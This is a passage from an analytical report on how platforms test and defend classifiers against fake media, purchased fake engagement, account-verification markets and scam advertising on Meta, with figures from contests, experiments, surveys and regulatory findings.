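WW comes closer to an adaptive opponent than a replay does, but its bots can choose only from the actions that engineers give them. They may find a new combination of known moves, but they can't recruit an accomplice or buy a hijacked account unless someone programs that option. A scammer bot whose reward depends on finding targets doesn't have to persuade anyone to send money. In 2020, Ahlgren and colleagues listed as an open problem how to improve the defences while the bots learn to counter them.

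### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

Facebook also asked outsiders for help, mainly to build classifiers rather than attack them. Its Deepfake Detection Challenge ran from December 2019 to March 2020 and offered $1 million in prizes. Contestants had to recognise deepfakes, defined for the contest as videos in which software had replaced one person's face with another's.

To make the videos for the DeepFake Detection Challenge, Facebook filmed 3,426 paid actors who had agreed to have their footage manipulated. It used 960 of them in the dataset and swapped their faces with several methods, mostly the kind found in freely available software (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020, *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset*).

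| | Training data | Public test | Hidden test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-second clips | 119,154 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of fakes | 84% | 50% | 50% |
| Origin | 486 actors | 214 other actors | Half from 260 further actors, half from the internet |
| Added distortions | None | In about 79% of clips | In about 79%, including new kinds |

Contestants could see their scores on the public test but not its videos. For the final ranking, Facebook ran their programs on the hidden test.

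According to Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020), the best model on the public test was right 82.56% of the time. The winning model, by Selim Seferbekov, was right 65.18% of the time on the hidden test, where guessing would give 50%. Seferbekov's model had ranked fourth on the public test, and Meta does not give its accuracy there, so the 17-point difference does not show how much one model's accuracy fell.

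The rankings are clearer evidence that the public test was a poor guide to the final results. The models that finished second to fifth had ranked 37th, 6th, 10th and 17th on the public test, and the public leader finished outside the top five. This may be partly because contestants submitted an average of about 17 models each and could adjust them to the public score.

Facebook ranked the models by log loss, which takes their confidence into account:

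log loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ.

Here N is the number of clips and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the right answer for clip i. Lower scores are better, and a program that always answers 50% scores 0.69. About 40% of the submissions scored worse than that.

The winner's log loss was 0.198 on the actors' clips and 0.661 on the internet videos, equivalent to a typical probability for the right answer of 82% and 52%. The model had learned to recognise Facebook's own fakes well, but on other people's it was barely better than always answering 50%. Log loss penalises confident mistakes heavily, though, so it understates how useful the models were. The best AUC on the internet videos was 0.734, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

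Half the test videos were fake, but fakes are far rarer on a platform, so precision would be much lower there. Dolhansky and colleagues suggest that the real share may be below one in a million. They correct for this by multiplying the number of false positives by how much rarer fakes are on the platform than in the test. A detector that flags 90 of 100 fakes and one of 100 genuine videos has a precision of 99% in the test, but almost all its flags would be wrong if fakes were a million times rarer.

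### Unfamiliar videos and determined forgers

The hidden test measured how well the models performed on unfamiliar videos, but nobody had designed those videos to defeat a particular model. Facebook applied the distortions at random, and other people had made the internet videos for their own purposes.

Dolhansky and colleagues found that, of the images and filters they laid over the videos, a flower crown was the hardest for the models to handle, although it covers only part of the forehead. A dog mask that covers the nose and mouth was among the easiest. Only some of the test videos had the crown, but a forger who discovered such a weakness could exploit it in every video, so the average over random distortions would underestimate the damage.

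A forger with access to the detector can also make several versions of a video and post the one that passes. If the detector catches 80% of fakes and the versions succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Versions of the same video have a lot in common, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above the 20% of fakes that pass in a fixed test.

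A detector can do poorly on unfamiliar data without helping an attacker. Facebook's hidden test included make-up tutorials and paintings because they were difficult to classify. A detector that flags these annoys honest users, but that mistake doesn't help a forger evade it.

After the contest, Facebook arranged a test closer to a real attack. Researchers from the University of Oxford, the National University of Singapore and the Technical University of Munich tried to trick the winning models before their release, and found ways to cause false positives and false negatives. The announcement gives no success rates.

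Newer contests still test entries on hidden data. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (2026) describes one with 337 participants, whose detectors had to cope with unknown kinds of damage to the images, including kinds a forger might add on purpose. Korshunov (2025) describes the DeepID contest for detecting forged identity documents, whose organisers also ran the entries on a private set of 20,000 real documents. Hidden data stop contestants from tuning their models to the test, but these contests don't let forgers respond to the finished detectors. In the 2021 phishing contest, attackers could keep changing their pages until they got past the detectors.

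### Flaws around the model

A team that attacks a whole product may find that the classifier isn't the weakest part. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) reports what a Microsoft team learned from attacking machine-learning systems with millions of users. The team had full access to the code and the models. The paper does not name the product.

The flaws were often in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. For example, a system might use one model to reject photographs of a screen and another to recognise faces. If the first model fails to reject an invalid picture, the second receives a kind of input it wasn't trained on. Making each model more accurate would not fix this kind of error.

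Checks on inputs were weaker than the models they protected, partly because engineers often can't define what a valid input is. Training data for such checks is also scarce. Evtimov and colleagues mention a dataset of only 18,000 examples for detecting fake voice recordings, compared with more than 65,000 in a dataset for transcribing speech.

Updates were also slow because some programs relied on stored outputs from an old model, so the company had to run both the old and new versions until it had enough new data. During that time, attackers could keep exploiting a weakness that the engineers already knew about. Evtimov and colleagues therefore recommend leaving the model unchanged and surrounding it with separate defences that a company can replace quickly.

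Their most encouraging finding is that attackers seldom succeeded on the first attempt, even when they knew everything about the system. Limiting failed attempts can therefore help a lot. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts will almost certainly succeed, but one with only five has about a 23% chance. On a social network, the benefit again depends on how well the platform detects fake accounts.

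Evtimov and colleagues do not say how many flaws they found or how many were in the models themselves. Their account shows that testing the model alone can miss serious problems, but not how often.

### How common such tests are

Few companies seem to have been ready for tests like this in 2020. Kumar and colleagues, who also worked at Microsoft, interviewed staff at 28 organisations. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they did not secure their machine-learning systems. (The paper's introduction says that 25 of the 28 lacked the right tools.) Only six were prepared to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst called such attacks "futuristic" and worried more about targeted phishing and malware.

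When asked which attack would harm them most, ten organisations chose poisoning and only two chose evasion, although evasion was the subject of about half the papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed. The organisations asked included ten cybersecurity companies but only one in social media analytics, so their answers are weak evidence about large platforms.

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners. Twenty-four of them (17%) had seen someone get around an AI system, but only five described an attack on machine learning itself. Three of the five cases were evasions, and the respondents doubted that two of those were deliberate. The other two were poisoning cases. In one, employees who labelled training data sabotaged the labels because they feared that automation would replace them.

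Another participant had seen users post different comments to find out what triggered the company's abuse and spam models, then share what they learned. The participant mentioned this in answer to a different question, so it is not among the five. Such cases suggest that a simple count of attacks can miss some that practitioners have noticed but classify as something else.

Grosse and colleagues found that organisations had more protective measures if someone had already got around their systems or if they expected an attack. This is consistent with companies investing after an incident, although the survey can't establish the cause. The sample probably overstates awareness, because the researchers recruited participants through their own contacts and online communities, and some people declined because they knew too little about the subject.

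Neither set of figures gives the share of companies that attack their own classifiers, and both are too old to describe current practice. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) revisits the subject with new industry interviews. The researchers set out to test whether people's backgrounds influence their concern about attacks, and whether time, money and ethics affect the adoption of defences.

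### Whether to protect the model or the system

Evtimov and colleagues conclude that researchers should worry less about making models resist tiny changes to their inputs. Few real attackers can make such changes, and no attacker is limited to them. It may be cheaper to make attacks unprofitable by limiting attempts or adding a second source of evidence than by improving the model.

Eykholt and colleagues add that when a test gives the attacker full access to the model, as in their hospital example, researchers look for defences inside the model and overlook the weak password or data leak that let the attacker in. They also argue that an attacker's preparations look very different from normal use, so the company has a chance to stop the attack before it succeeds.

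Attacks on the model matter because the model is part of the system. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attack on a model inside a malware detector that required changing only a few bytes of a file. The paper predicts more such cases, because companies now build models into products that don't appear to contain any machine learning. If the rest of the product relies on the model's answer, a good defence elsewhere may never be used. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) also treats attacks on the model as a mandatory part of any evaluation, and lists testing only in the laboratory as a common fault.

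Evtimov and colleagues acknowledge that the defences around a model may also be models with the same weaknesses. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks for unrelated reasons, only 1% get past both, but if they miss the same attacks, 10% still get through.

Both sides want researchers to attack complete products, so they differ mainly over how much effort should go into the model itself. The argument for working on the whole system before the model is convincing for a spam filter that runs on a company's own servers, is backed by several other layers of defence and gives attackers little feedback. It is much weaker for a filter like the one in Chrome, which attackers could copy and test in private, and for any lightweight first model that determines which cases reach the better defences.

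## Buying fake engagement to test platforms from outside

Facebook and Microsoft tested their defences with inside access and chose what to publish. Outsiders can test them only with services that anyone can buy. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, which NATO accredits but does not command, has bought fake likes, comments and followers since 2019 to see how many the platforms remove.

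### Following a purchase

The centre's researchers open accounts under false names, publish harmless posts and order engagement from commercial sellers. Few other people react to these posts, so the researchers can attribute nearly all the engagement to their order. They record which accounts delivered it, and weeks later they check how many of those accounts still exist and how much of the engagement remains. The share still in place is the survival rate.

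Buying fake engagement gives outsiders a set of cases they know to be abusive, which they rarely have. The platform also has no influence on the sample, as it does when Meta publishes its own figures for fake accounts. But the sample includes only accounts that got through sign-up and reached a seller, so it can't show how many attempts the platform stopped earlier. Some of the accounts may also belong to real people, because some services act through their customers' own accounts.

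Displayed totals can hide how much purchased engagement a platform has removed. Bay and Fredheim (2019), in *Falling Behind*, found that Instagram's counters for likes and comments never went down, so they had to compare lists of accounts. At least one seller also promised to replace engagement that disappeared. If a platform removes 40 of 100 purchased likes and the seller adds 40 new ones, the total is still 100, and the platform appears to have removed nothing.

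A four-week survival rate, like Meta's count of removed accounts, doesn't show how long each fake like or account lasted. In 2019, the first removals usually came three to five days after the purchase.

### The experiment of 2025

In *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) tested seven platforms between September and November 2025 by buying fake engagement from ten sellers. They used 28 accounts of their own and 126 posts, and identified 30,011 accounts that delivered more than 100,000 units of engagement, mostly likes and views.

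They put the cost at €252, or about a quarter of a cent per unit. They give the same figure for a separate test with advertisements, so one of the two may be a mistake. Their ten cryptocurrency payments to sellers totalled about $230, which suggests the order of magnitude is right.

The account prices in the table are averages from three online markets. TikTok has two engagement figures because the report's text and table give different numbers.

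| Platform | Accounts removed after five weeks | Engagement removed after four weeks | Price of a fake account, in euro cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 30% | 71.5 |
| X | 82% | 57% | 1.3 |
| YouTube | 55% | 44% | 6.7 |
| Bluesky | 55% | 0% | 11.6 |
| Facebook | 39% | 21% | 8.6 |
| Instagram | 22% | 16% | 0.8 |
| TikTok | 4% | 17% or 32% | 7.2 |

VKontakte, a Russian social network, closed nearly all the accounts but left most of their likes and comments in place. Bluesky closed more than half and removed no engagement. TikTok removed some of the engagement but left almost every account open and able to fill more orders. A platform's rank therefore depends on whether the buyer cares about the accounts or the engagement they delivered.

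TikTok was the only platform that agreed to discuss the results. The researchers gave it a sample of the manipulated posts, and it removed the fake engagement from those posts but not from the ones they had not shared. TikTok could evidently recognise the fake engagement once someone pointed it out, but its routine checks had missed it.

The percentages depend on the sellers as well as the platforms. Bay and Fredheim thought that the quality of the seller usually mattered more than the platform to whether an order succeeded. In the 2025 test with advertisements, the researchers bought comments for their adverts. After three days Instagram had 340% of the number ordered, Facebook less than 1% and TikTok none. The centre interprets the missing comments as resistance by the platform, but a seller who takes the money and delivers nothing would produce the same result.

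Sellers also share suppliers. In 2019 the researchers found individual Twitter accounts that were each used by five or more sellers. If one supplier provides 80% of the accounts in a test and the platform closes that supplier's whole stock, the removal rate jumps to at least 80%, even if the platform removes no other accounts. Thousands of accounts from a few suppliers therefore give much less certainty about the removal rate than the same number of independent accounts.

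### What has changed since 2019

In 2019 Bay and Fredheim paid 16 sellers a total of €300 for about 54,000 units of fake engagement on four platforms. Four weeks later, four in five units were still online. They then reported 100 of the accounts that had supplied the engagement on each platform, and more than 95% of those accounts were still active three weeks later.

The average share of accounts removed rose from about 20% in 2019 to 50% in 2025, a large improvement, when each of the four platforms is counted equally. The original averages of 17% and 50.4% are not comparable, because the first counts every account equally and the second counts every platform equally. Instagram supplied 14,330 of the 18,739 accounts in 2019 and removed few of them, which pulled that year's average down to 17%.

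The evidence on engagement is much less encouraging. The next table compares the four platforms by their average per-post reduction in engagement in 2019.

| Platform | Accounts removed, 2019 | Accounts removed, 2025 | Engagement removed, 2019 | Engagement removed, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (then Twitter) | 35% | 82% | 60% | 57% |
| YouTube | 11% | 55% | 43% | 44% |
| Facebook | 21% | 39% | 26% | 21% |
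| Instagram | 14% | 22% | 1% | 16% |

By this measure, only Instagram improved noticeably. The 2025 report does not explain whether it averaged over posts or over all the engagement, which affects the result. For 2019, averaging over posts and then over the four platforms gives a survival rate of about 68%, well below the headline figure of four in five. The centre's later reports start their series in 2020, when 97% of the engagement on YouTube survived. Either YouTube became much worse at removing fake engagement within a year or the calculation changed. Within the later series, every platform tested in both 2020 and 2025 removed more in 2025.

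Other changes also limit the comparison. The researchers checked the accounts after six weeks in 2019 and after five in 2025. They estimated YouTube's account removals in 2019 from deleted comments. They also added TikTok, VKontakte and Bluesky over the years. VKontakte removed 2% of the accounts in 2024 and 96% in 2025, for reasons unknown outside the company. That increase makes up nearly half of the rise in the average across the six platforms tested in both years.

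The averages for earlier years differ between editions. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk, 2024), an earlier edition, gave average account removals of 25% for 2021, 16% for 2022 and 15% for 2024. The 2025 edition gives 20%, 14% and 13%. Dividing the sum of the old platform figures by seven instead of six produces these lower numbers, so the newer edition may have counted Bluesky as zero in years when nobody tested it. This makes the recent progress look slightly better than it was.

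The size of the order may matter too. Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk spent only €58 on 44 posts and suspected their test had escaped detection because it was small. The 2025 test used about four times as much purchased engagement. Platforms may have removed more of it because they had improved or because a larger order is easier to notice.

The researchers also shortened the reporting test, waiting five days after reporting accounts in 2025, compared with three weeks in 2019. Facebook removed nearly a quarter of the accounts reported in 2025. X removed only 2.5%, but it had already closed 82% of the accounts in the experiment. If the researchers reported only accounts that were still open, those on X had already got past the checks that caught the others, so X's low removal rate may partly reflect its earlier success.

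### The price of a phone number

Sellers of likes need accounts, and most platforms ask for a phone number when someone opens one. The platform texts a code to that number, and the new user types it in. Companies with thousands of SIM cards now receive these codes for paying customers.

In *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025), Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index to track this market. It records the daily price of a phone verification for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries, and how many verifications each seller has in stock. The team found 17 sellers and selected the ten with the most web traffic. The index uses four of these at a time and keeps the others in reserve, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*.

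These prices can go into the profit condition from the start of the report, p × v > c. If a surviving account is worth $1 to an attacker and verification is the only cost, the attacker breaks even when the survival rate equals the verification price in dollars. The prices below are averages across platforms for the year to July 2025.

| Country of the phone number | Average price | Break-even survival rate |
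|---|---|---|
| Russia | $0.08 | 8% |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | 10% |
| United States | $0.26 | 26% |
| Australia | $3.24 | None, even if every account survives |
| Japan | $4.93 | None, even if every account survives |

An attacker loses money if the platform closes more than 74% of accounts registered with American phone numbers, or more than 90% of those registered with British ones, before they earn anything. If the platform hides where an account comes from, an attacker who wants to reach Americans can use British numbers, so the price of numbers in the cheapest country tends to determine attackers' costs whichever country they target.

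Failed verifications raise the cost of a working account. When the Cambridge team tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large seller's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. If the buyer pays 26 cents for every attempt, each working account costs about $1.24 from the first seller and at most 29 cents from the second. The first seller's accounts are too expensive for our attacker even if none is ever closed. The advertised price does not reflect this difference, which the team attributes largely to virtual numbers. These are cheap, but many platforms now recognise and block them.

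The $1 is an assumption, and an account's actual value depends on what it is used for and how long it lasts. A scammer may earn far more than that from one victim, while an account that only delivers likes may never earn $1. Attackers also pay for network addresses and sometimes for solving CAPTCHAs, so the break-even rate is higher than one calculated from the verification price alone.

### What a price measures

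Bay and Fredheim consider the cost of manipulation a good indicator of a platform's defences, because sellers have to replace closed accounts and repair software that stops working. But they could not tell whether YouTube was the most expensive platform to manipulate in 2019 because of its defences or because its views were popular with buyers.

The Cambridge prices have the same problem. Prices are high in Japan and Australia because SIM cards cost more there and buyers have to show photo identification, and platforms control neither. One SIM card can also serve hundreds of platforms. According to the University of Cambridge, sellers recover its cost from the popular ones, such as Facebook and Telegram, and earn extra from the rest. A small platform's price may therefore be low because sales for popular platforms have already covered the cost of the card.

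Demand can change the price even when the defences stay the same. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the average price of a verification rose by 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram. These apps show an account's phone number, so a campaign needs numbers from the country it wants to influence. The researchers found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram, where foreign accounts are harder to recognise. This supports their explanation that election campaigns increased demand, but the two apps could also have raised the price by tightening their checks before elections.

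Better detection can make accounts cheaper. Checks at sign-up raise the seller's costs, but removing accounts after the sale makes them worth less to buyers. A buyer who values a surviving account at 10 cents would pay up to 9 cents per account if 90% survive, but at most 1.8 cents if only 18% do. This may be why accounts on X cost only 1.3 cents when X removed 82% of them, though the low price could have other causes, such as a large stock of old accounts.

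The price of engagement works differently because the seller often bears the loss when accounts disappear. The centre compares the price of a basket of 100 likes, 100 comments, 100 followers and 1,000 views. In 2025 the basket was most expensive on X, which removed the most fake engagement, and cheapest on Bluesky, which removed none. That fits the idea that prices reflect how well a platform defends itself, but the basket price can hide a type of engagement that is almost undefended. Even on X, €10 bought 156,000 views.

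### When the platform helps the researchers

A study of Twitter shows more directly how prices respond to enforcement. For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues bought 121,027 fake Twitter accounts from 27 sellers over ten months. Twitter permitted the purchases and gave them access to the accounts' sign-up records, which outside researchers normally can't see.

Prices ranged from 1 to 20 cents per account, with a median of 4 cents, and hardly changed over time. Barriers at sign-up raised them. Accounts with a confirmed email address cost 4.7 cents on average, compared with 3 cents for those without. For Facebook accounts, which the researchers did not buy, sellers asked 10 cents without phone verification and between 45 cents and $1.50 with it. When Twitter required a CAPTCHA, it stopped 92% of the sellers' attempts, but they kept trying until enough succeeded.

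Twitter mostly looked for spam after an account had started sending it, so sellers could keep unused accounts in stock, and did so for a median of 31 days. Twitter had suspended only 8% of the purchased accounts that remained unused. Thomas and colleagues therefore built a classifier that recognised how each seller's software registered accounts. It used patterns in names and email addresses, the sign-up steps completed and the time taken to fill in the form. It identified 95% of the accounts they had bought and several million others registered over the previous year.

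Twitter then suspended all the accounts the classifier had found. The researchers immediately placed new orders with the ten sellers they believed had the largest stocks, and 90% of the 14,067 accounts they received were already suspended. Two weeks later, the share had fallen to 54%. The researchers saw no appreciable rise in prices.

At the median price of 4 cents, and without refunds or replacements, a working account cost about 40 cents right after the suspension and about 9 cents two weeks later. The advertised price alone would not have shown the tenfold increase in real cost, and first-day survival rates would not have shown how quickly the sellers recovered. Researchers therefore need both price and survival data from the same purchases over several weeks.

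The sellers recovered because they could register new accounts. Thomas and colleagues warned that their classifier would lose accuracy once sellers adapted to it. They had used it only on past registrations, which nobody could change. They recommended checking accounts at sign-up and making registration more expensive. They also began working with Twitter to add their method to its live defences.

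They estimated that the 27 sellers had earned between $127,000 and $459,000 in a year from Twitter accounts. Some engagement sellers also seem to be small businesses. In the 2025 experiment, Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit traced payments to four sellers' cryptocurrency addresses. The address that received the most, which the centre links to a Russian operator, had taken in about $265,000 in 26 months. This figure is a minimum, because sellers can use many addresses and the unit could reliably trace only four of the ten payments.

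### The innocent users missing from the test

Neither the centre's experiments nor the Cambridge index measures false positives. A platform that closed every account, real or fake, would get a perfect score for removals and might also drive up the price of a fake account. Requiring every new user to show a passport would raise the price too, but it would exclude honest people who don't have one. VKontakte's 96% could reflect an excellent classifier or one that also flags a lot of genuine activity, and the experiment can't distinguish them.

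Thomas and colleagues could estimate how many suspensions were mistaken because Twitter saw the appeals. Only 0.08% of the suspended accounts asked for reinstatement, and Twitter's staff judged 93% of those requests to be fraudulent. About 0.006% of suspensions were therefore apparently mistaken, or about 170 in every 3 million.

The estimate assumes that everyone Twitter suspended by mistake appealed, but some may have stopped using the site or given up at the CAPTCHA required to appeal. If only one in ten appealed, there would be about 1,700 mistakes in the example, still a tiny share of 3 million. A manual check of several thousand accounts also found a precision of 99.99%.

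Outsiders could look for mistaken removals by monitoring volunteers' genuine accounts alongside the purchased ones. They would need far more than the 28 accounts that the centre opened for its own posts. If a platform wrongly closed one genuine account in 1,000 during the test, researchers would have to monitor about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one wrongful closure.

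## Scam advertisements on Meta: where the threshold is set and who checks

Fraudulent advertisers, unlike sellers of fake likes, pay the platform directly, so Meta loses revenue when it bans them. In November 2025 Reuters published an investigation by Horwitz, who had obtained internal documents on how Meta handled this conflict of interest.

### Reuters' findings and Meta's reply

In late 2024 Meta projected that about 10% of its annual revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods, including fraudulent shops and investment schemes, illegal online casinos and banned medical products. In December 2024 staff estimated that Meta showed its users 15 billion "higher-risk" scam advertisements a day, meaning ones with clear signs of fraud. TheWrap's *Meta Rakes in Over $16 Billion on Fraudulent Ads* reports that these brought in about $7 billion a year. That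 is roughly $1.28 per thousand times shown.

Detection was only part of the problem, because Meta's software had already marked many of these advertisers as suspicious. The company banned them only if its automated systems put the likelihood of fraud at 95% or more. It charged higher prices to advertisers below that threshold who still looked likely to be fraudsters. Staff also wrote weekly reports on the "Scammiest Scammers", according to Gulf Times' *Internal documents show Meta is earning a fortune*.

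Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the 10% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" and that it counted many legitimate advertisements. He did not give a corrected figure. The objection is plausible because a classifier broad enough to find most scams will also flag many honest advertisers. If half of the $16 billion came from legitimate advertisements, the true share would be about 5%. The objection applies less to the $7 billion, since that estimate covered only advertisements with clear signs of fraud.

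Meta says it removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them, according to Markovic (2026) in *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads*. It also removed 16 million accounts linked to criminal scam centres, according to Hindustan Times' *EU says Meta failing to protect Facebook, Instagram users from scam ads*. The 159 million can't be compared with the 15 billion a day, which counts every time someone saw a scam advertisement, because a single advertisement may appear thousands of times. People may also have seen the advertisements that Meta removed before anyone reported them, and the 92%, like Meta's 99.90% for fake accounts, doesn't measure recall.

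### How the higher prices work

Meta sells advertising space by auction. When someone opens Instagram, software picks a winner from the advertisers who want to reach that person, based on their bids and how the person is likely to react. Under a scheme that the trade publication PPC Land calls "penalty bids", suspected fraudsters had to pay more to win.

In a simplified example, a shop offers 1 cent to show its advertisement and a suspected scammer offers 1.2 cents. If Meta counts only 70% of the suspect's offer, that offer counts as 0.84 cents and the shop wins. To win, the suspect would have to offer more than 1.43 cents. A scammer who earns 1.3 cents each time the advertisement appears gives up, but one who earns 3 cents can still outbid the shop and pay Meta more than before.

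Stone told Reuters that the scheme was meant to reduce scam advertising, and that tests had shown fewer reports of scams and slightly lower advertising revenue. A fall in revenue is evidence that Meta did not introduce the scheme to profit from scammers. But the scheme drives out the scammers with the thinnest margins first, and those who remain may take the most from each victim. Honest advertisers whom Meta suspects also pay more.

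### What a 95% threshold implies

Let p be the true probability that an advertiser is a scammer, B the cost of banning an honest advertiser, and M the cost of leaving a scammer active. A ban does harm only if the advertiser is honest, so its expected cost is (1 − p)B. The expected cost of leaving the account open is pM. A ban is therefore worthwhile when

pM > (1 − p)B, or p > B / (B + M).

If the threshold is 95%, B / (B + M) = 0.95, which gives B = 19M. Whoever sets this threshold treats a wrong ban as 19 times as bad as a missed scammer.

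For example, among 100 advertisers who each have a 90% probability of being a scammer, about 90 are scammers and ten are honest. With a 95% threshold, Meta leaves all 100 active, which makes sense only if banning the ten honest advertisers would do more harm than the 90 scammers will.

The calculation assumes that the score is a true probability, which Perspective's toxicity scores showed can be doubtful. If only 80% of the advertisers with a score of 95% are scammers, the implied ratio is 4 to 1. The Reuters findings do not include a test of the accuracy of Meta's scores. The threshold implies a ratio whatever Meta's reasons for choosing it, and nobody has shown that Meta chose 95% by weighing the two kinds of error.

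### Whose costs count

The result depends on whose losses go into B and M. In an invented example, an honest shop would bring Meta $950 in profit, and banning it would cost Meta that profit and the shop another $3,050. A scammer also brings Meta $950 but costs Meta $1,000 in complaints, fines and lost users, for a net loss of $50. The scammer's victims lose $15,950.

| Costs counted | Wrong ban | Missed scammer | Threshold |
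|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's only | $950 | $50 | 95% |
| Meta's, the shop's and the victims' | $4,000 | $16,000 | 20% |

Meta's managers considered revenue when they planned enforcement. According to Horwitz, a document from February 2025 said the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of revenue, or about $135 million in the first half of the year. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Staff also expected fines of up to $1 billion, far less than the $7 billion a year that the higher-risk advertisements brought in.

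The victims' losses are harder to estimate. Hindustan Times cites official estimates that European consumers lost €4.2 billion to payment fraud in 2025, but that figure includes fraud unrelated to advertisements.

Meta could object that the formula ignores its third option, the higher price. Suppose the higher price prevents half of a scammer's harm and costs an honest advertiser $1,000. Replacing it with a ban would then prevent another $8,000 of harm if the advertiser is a scammer, and cost another $3,000 if the advertiser is honest. With everyone's costs included, the threshold for a ban rises from 20% to 3,000 / (3,000 + 8,000), or about 27%. The higher price would have to prevent about 99% of the harm to justify a 95% threshold.

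### The case for caution

A small shop that finds most of its customers through Instagram may not survive a ban. Each time the threshold is lowered, it also harms more honest advertisers than the time before, because the newly included group contains more of them. The next table shows an invented set of suspicious advertisers.

| Probability of fraud | Advertisers | Scammers | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|
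| 97% | 10,000 | 9,700 | 300 |
| 85% | 10,000 | 8,500 | 1,500 |
| 50% | 20,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

With a threshold of 95%, the platform bans only the first group. If it lowers the threshold to 80%, it bans nearly twice as many scammers but six times as many honest advertisers. Precision falls only from 97% to 91%, so a manager who looks at precision alone might hardly notice the additional harm. If the platform also bans the third group, it bans 11,800 honest advertisers in total.

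BBC News reported in July 2025 that Instagram had permanently banned three people after falsely accusing them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. Meta restored their accounts after the BBC raised the cases with its press office. More than 100 other people told the BBC that Meta had wrongly banned them. These complaints don't show how often Meta makes such errors, and they come from ordinary users, not advertisers. Meta's published precision isn't broken down for advertisers either.

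People Meta bans by mistake may also struggle to get the decision reversed. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram users could not effectively challenge moderation decisions (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). A poor appeals process makes each wrong ban more expensive, which justifies a higher threshold. If a quick appeal cut the cost of a wrong ban in the earlier example from $4,000 to $1,000, the threshold would fall from 20% to about 6%. A company that cites wrongful bans as a reason to tolerate scammers can therefore reduce both problems by fixing its appeals process.

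A high threshold also delays action, because the platform has to gather more evidence while more people see the advertisement. If 1% of new advertisers are scammers and each user report multiplies the odds of fraud by four, the probability of fraud is 72% after four reports, 91% after five, and above 95% only after six. The platform could pause the advertiser's campaigns after the fourth report and have a person review them, which would harm an honest shop much less than a permanent ban. The platform would first have to check that the reports are genuine, or a competitor could stop the shop's advertising with four false ones.

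### Preparing for the inspectors

Outsiders can look for scams in Meta's Ad Library, a public database of advertisements on its platforms. According to internal documents that Horwitz described in a later article, Meta's staff learned which searches Japanese regulators used to do this, ran the same searches, and removed the suspicious advertisements they found.

Stone replied that these removals also took the advertisements off Meta's platforms. He said Meta's teams regularly check the library and that fewer scams there mean fewer scams on the platforms.

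The first point is fair, because a scam that Meta has removed can no longer reach anyone. The second holds only if the results of the regulators' searches are still representative of all the scam advertisements running. Suppose 10,000 scam advertisements are running in Japan and the regulators' searches find 500 of them. If Meta removes 480 of those, the regulators see a fall of 96%, but the total has fallen by only 4.8%. Meta has adapted to a fixed test, as spammers do when they learn what a filter looks for.

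Meta had good reason to use the regulators' search terms to find scams, but after it did, the same searches could no longer measure how common scams were. TikTok caused a similar problem when it cleaned up only the posts researchers had shown it.

Regulators can make their checks harder to game by keeping the searches secret and changing them often. A random sample of all the advertisements people saw, including ones nobody had thought to search for, would be better still. Regulators would need either the platform's cooperation or a large group of volunteers who record what appears on their screens.

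### The Commission's preliminary findings

On 3 December 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had breached the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. Its investigation found that millions of scam advertisements had generated billions of impressions (appearances on someone's screen) in the EU (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*). Without the total number of impressions, these figures do not show what share of the advertising was fraudulent.

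The Commission alleges that Meta did not properly assess the likelihood and severity of harm from scam advertisements. In particular, it says Meta paid too little attention to tactics fraudsters use repeatedly, such as AI-generated videos or images of public figures claiming to have got rich from an investment. People who click on these advertisements usually reach a fake website that asks for their payment details. According to the press release, which Smalley quotes in *European Commission* (2026), the risk "remained largely unchanged" over Meta's first four annual risk assessments.

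The Commission also says that Meta failed to introduce or adapt measures to detect fake accounts that post scam advertisements in large numbers, often automatically, and that users lacked adequate tools to report the scams they recognised. A senior EU official told reporters that Meta's existing measures were "easily circumventable" and did not adequately establish who the advertisers were, according to Hindustan Times.

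According to *Meta faces fines as EU accuses it of failing to protect Facebook* (2026), the Commission wants Meta to verify advertisers, make it easy to report many suspected scams, and exchange warnings with trusted organisations such as banks. Verification would make it harder to replace a banned account, provided scammers can't easily borrow or buy someone else's identity. Banks could supply some of the labels Meta lacks, because they hear from victims who have lost money. These labels would still arrive late, as they do for payment companies.

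Meta rejects the findings. Stone said they left out work that users don't see, and cited the 159 million removals. The company says it already verifies some advertisers and uses AI to detect celebrity impersonation (WPXI, *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*). As with fake accounts, the number of removals doesn't show whether the risk fell.

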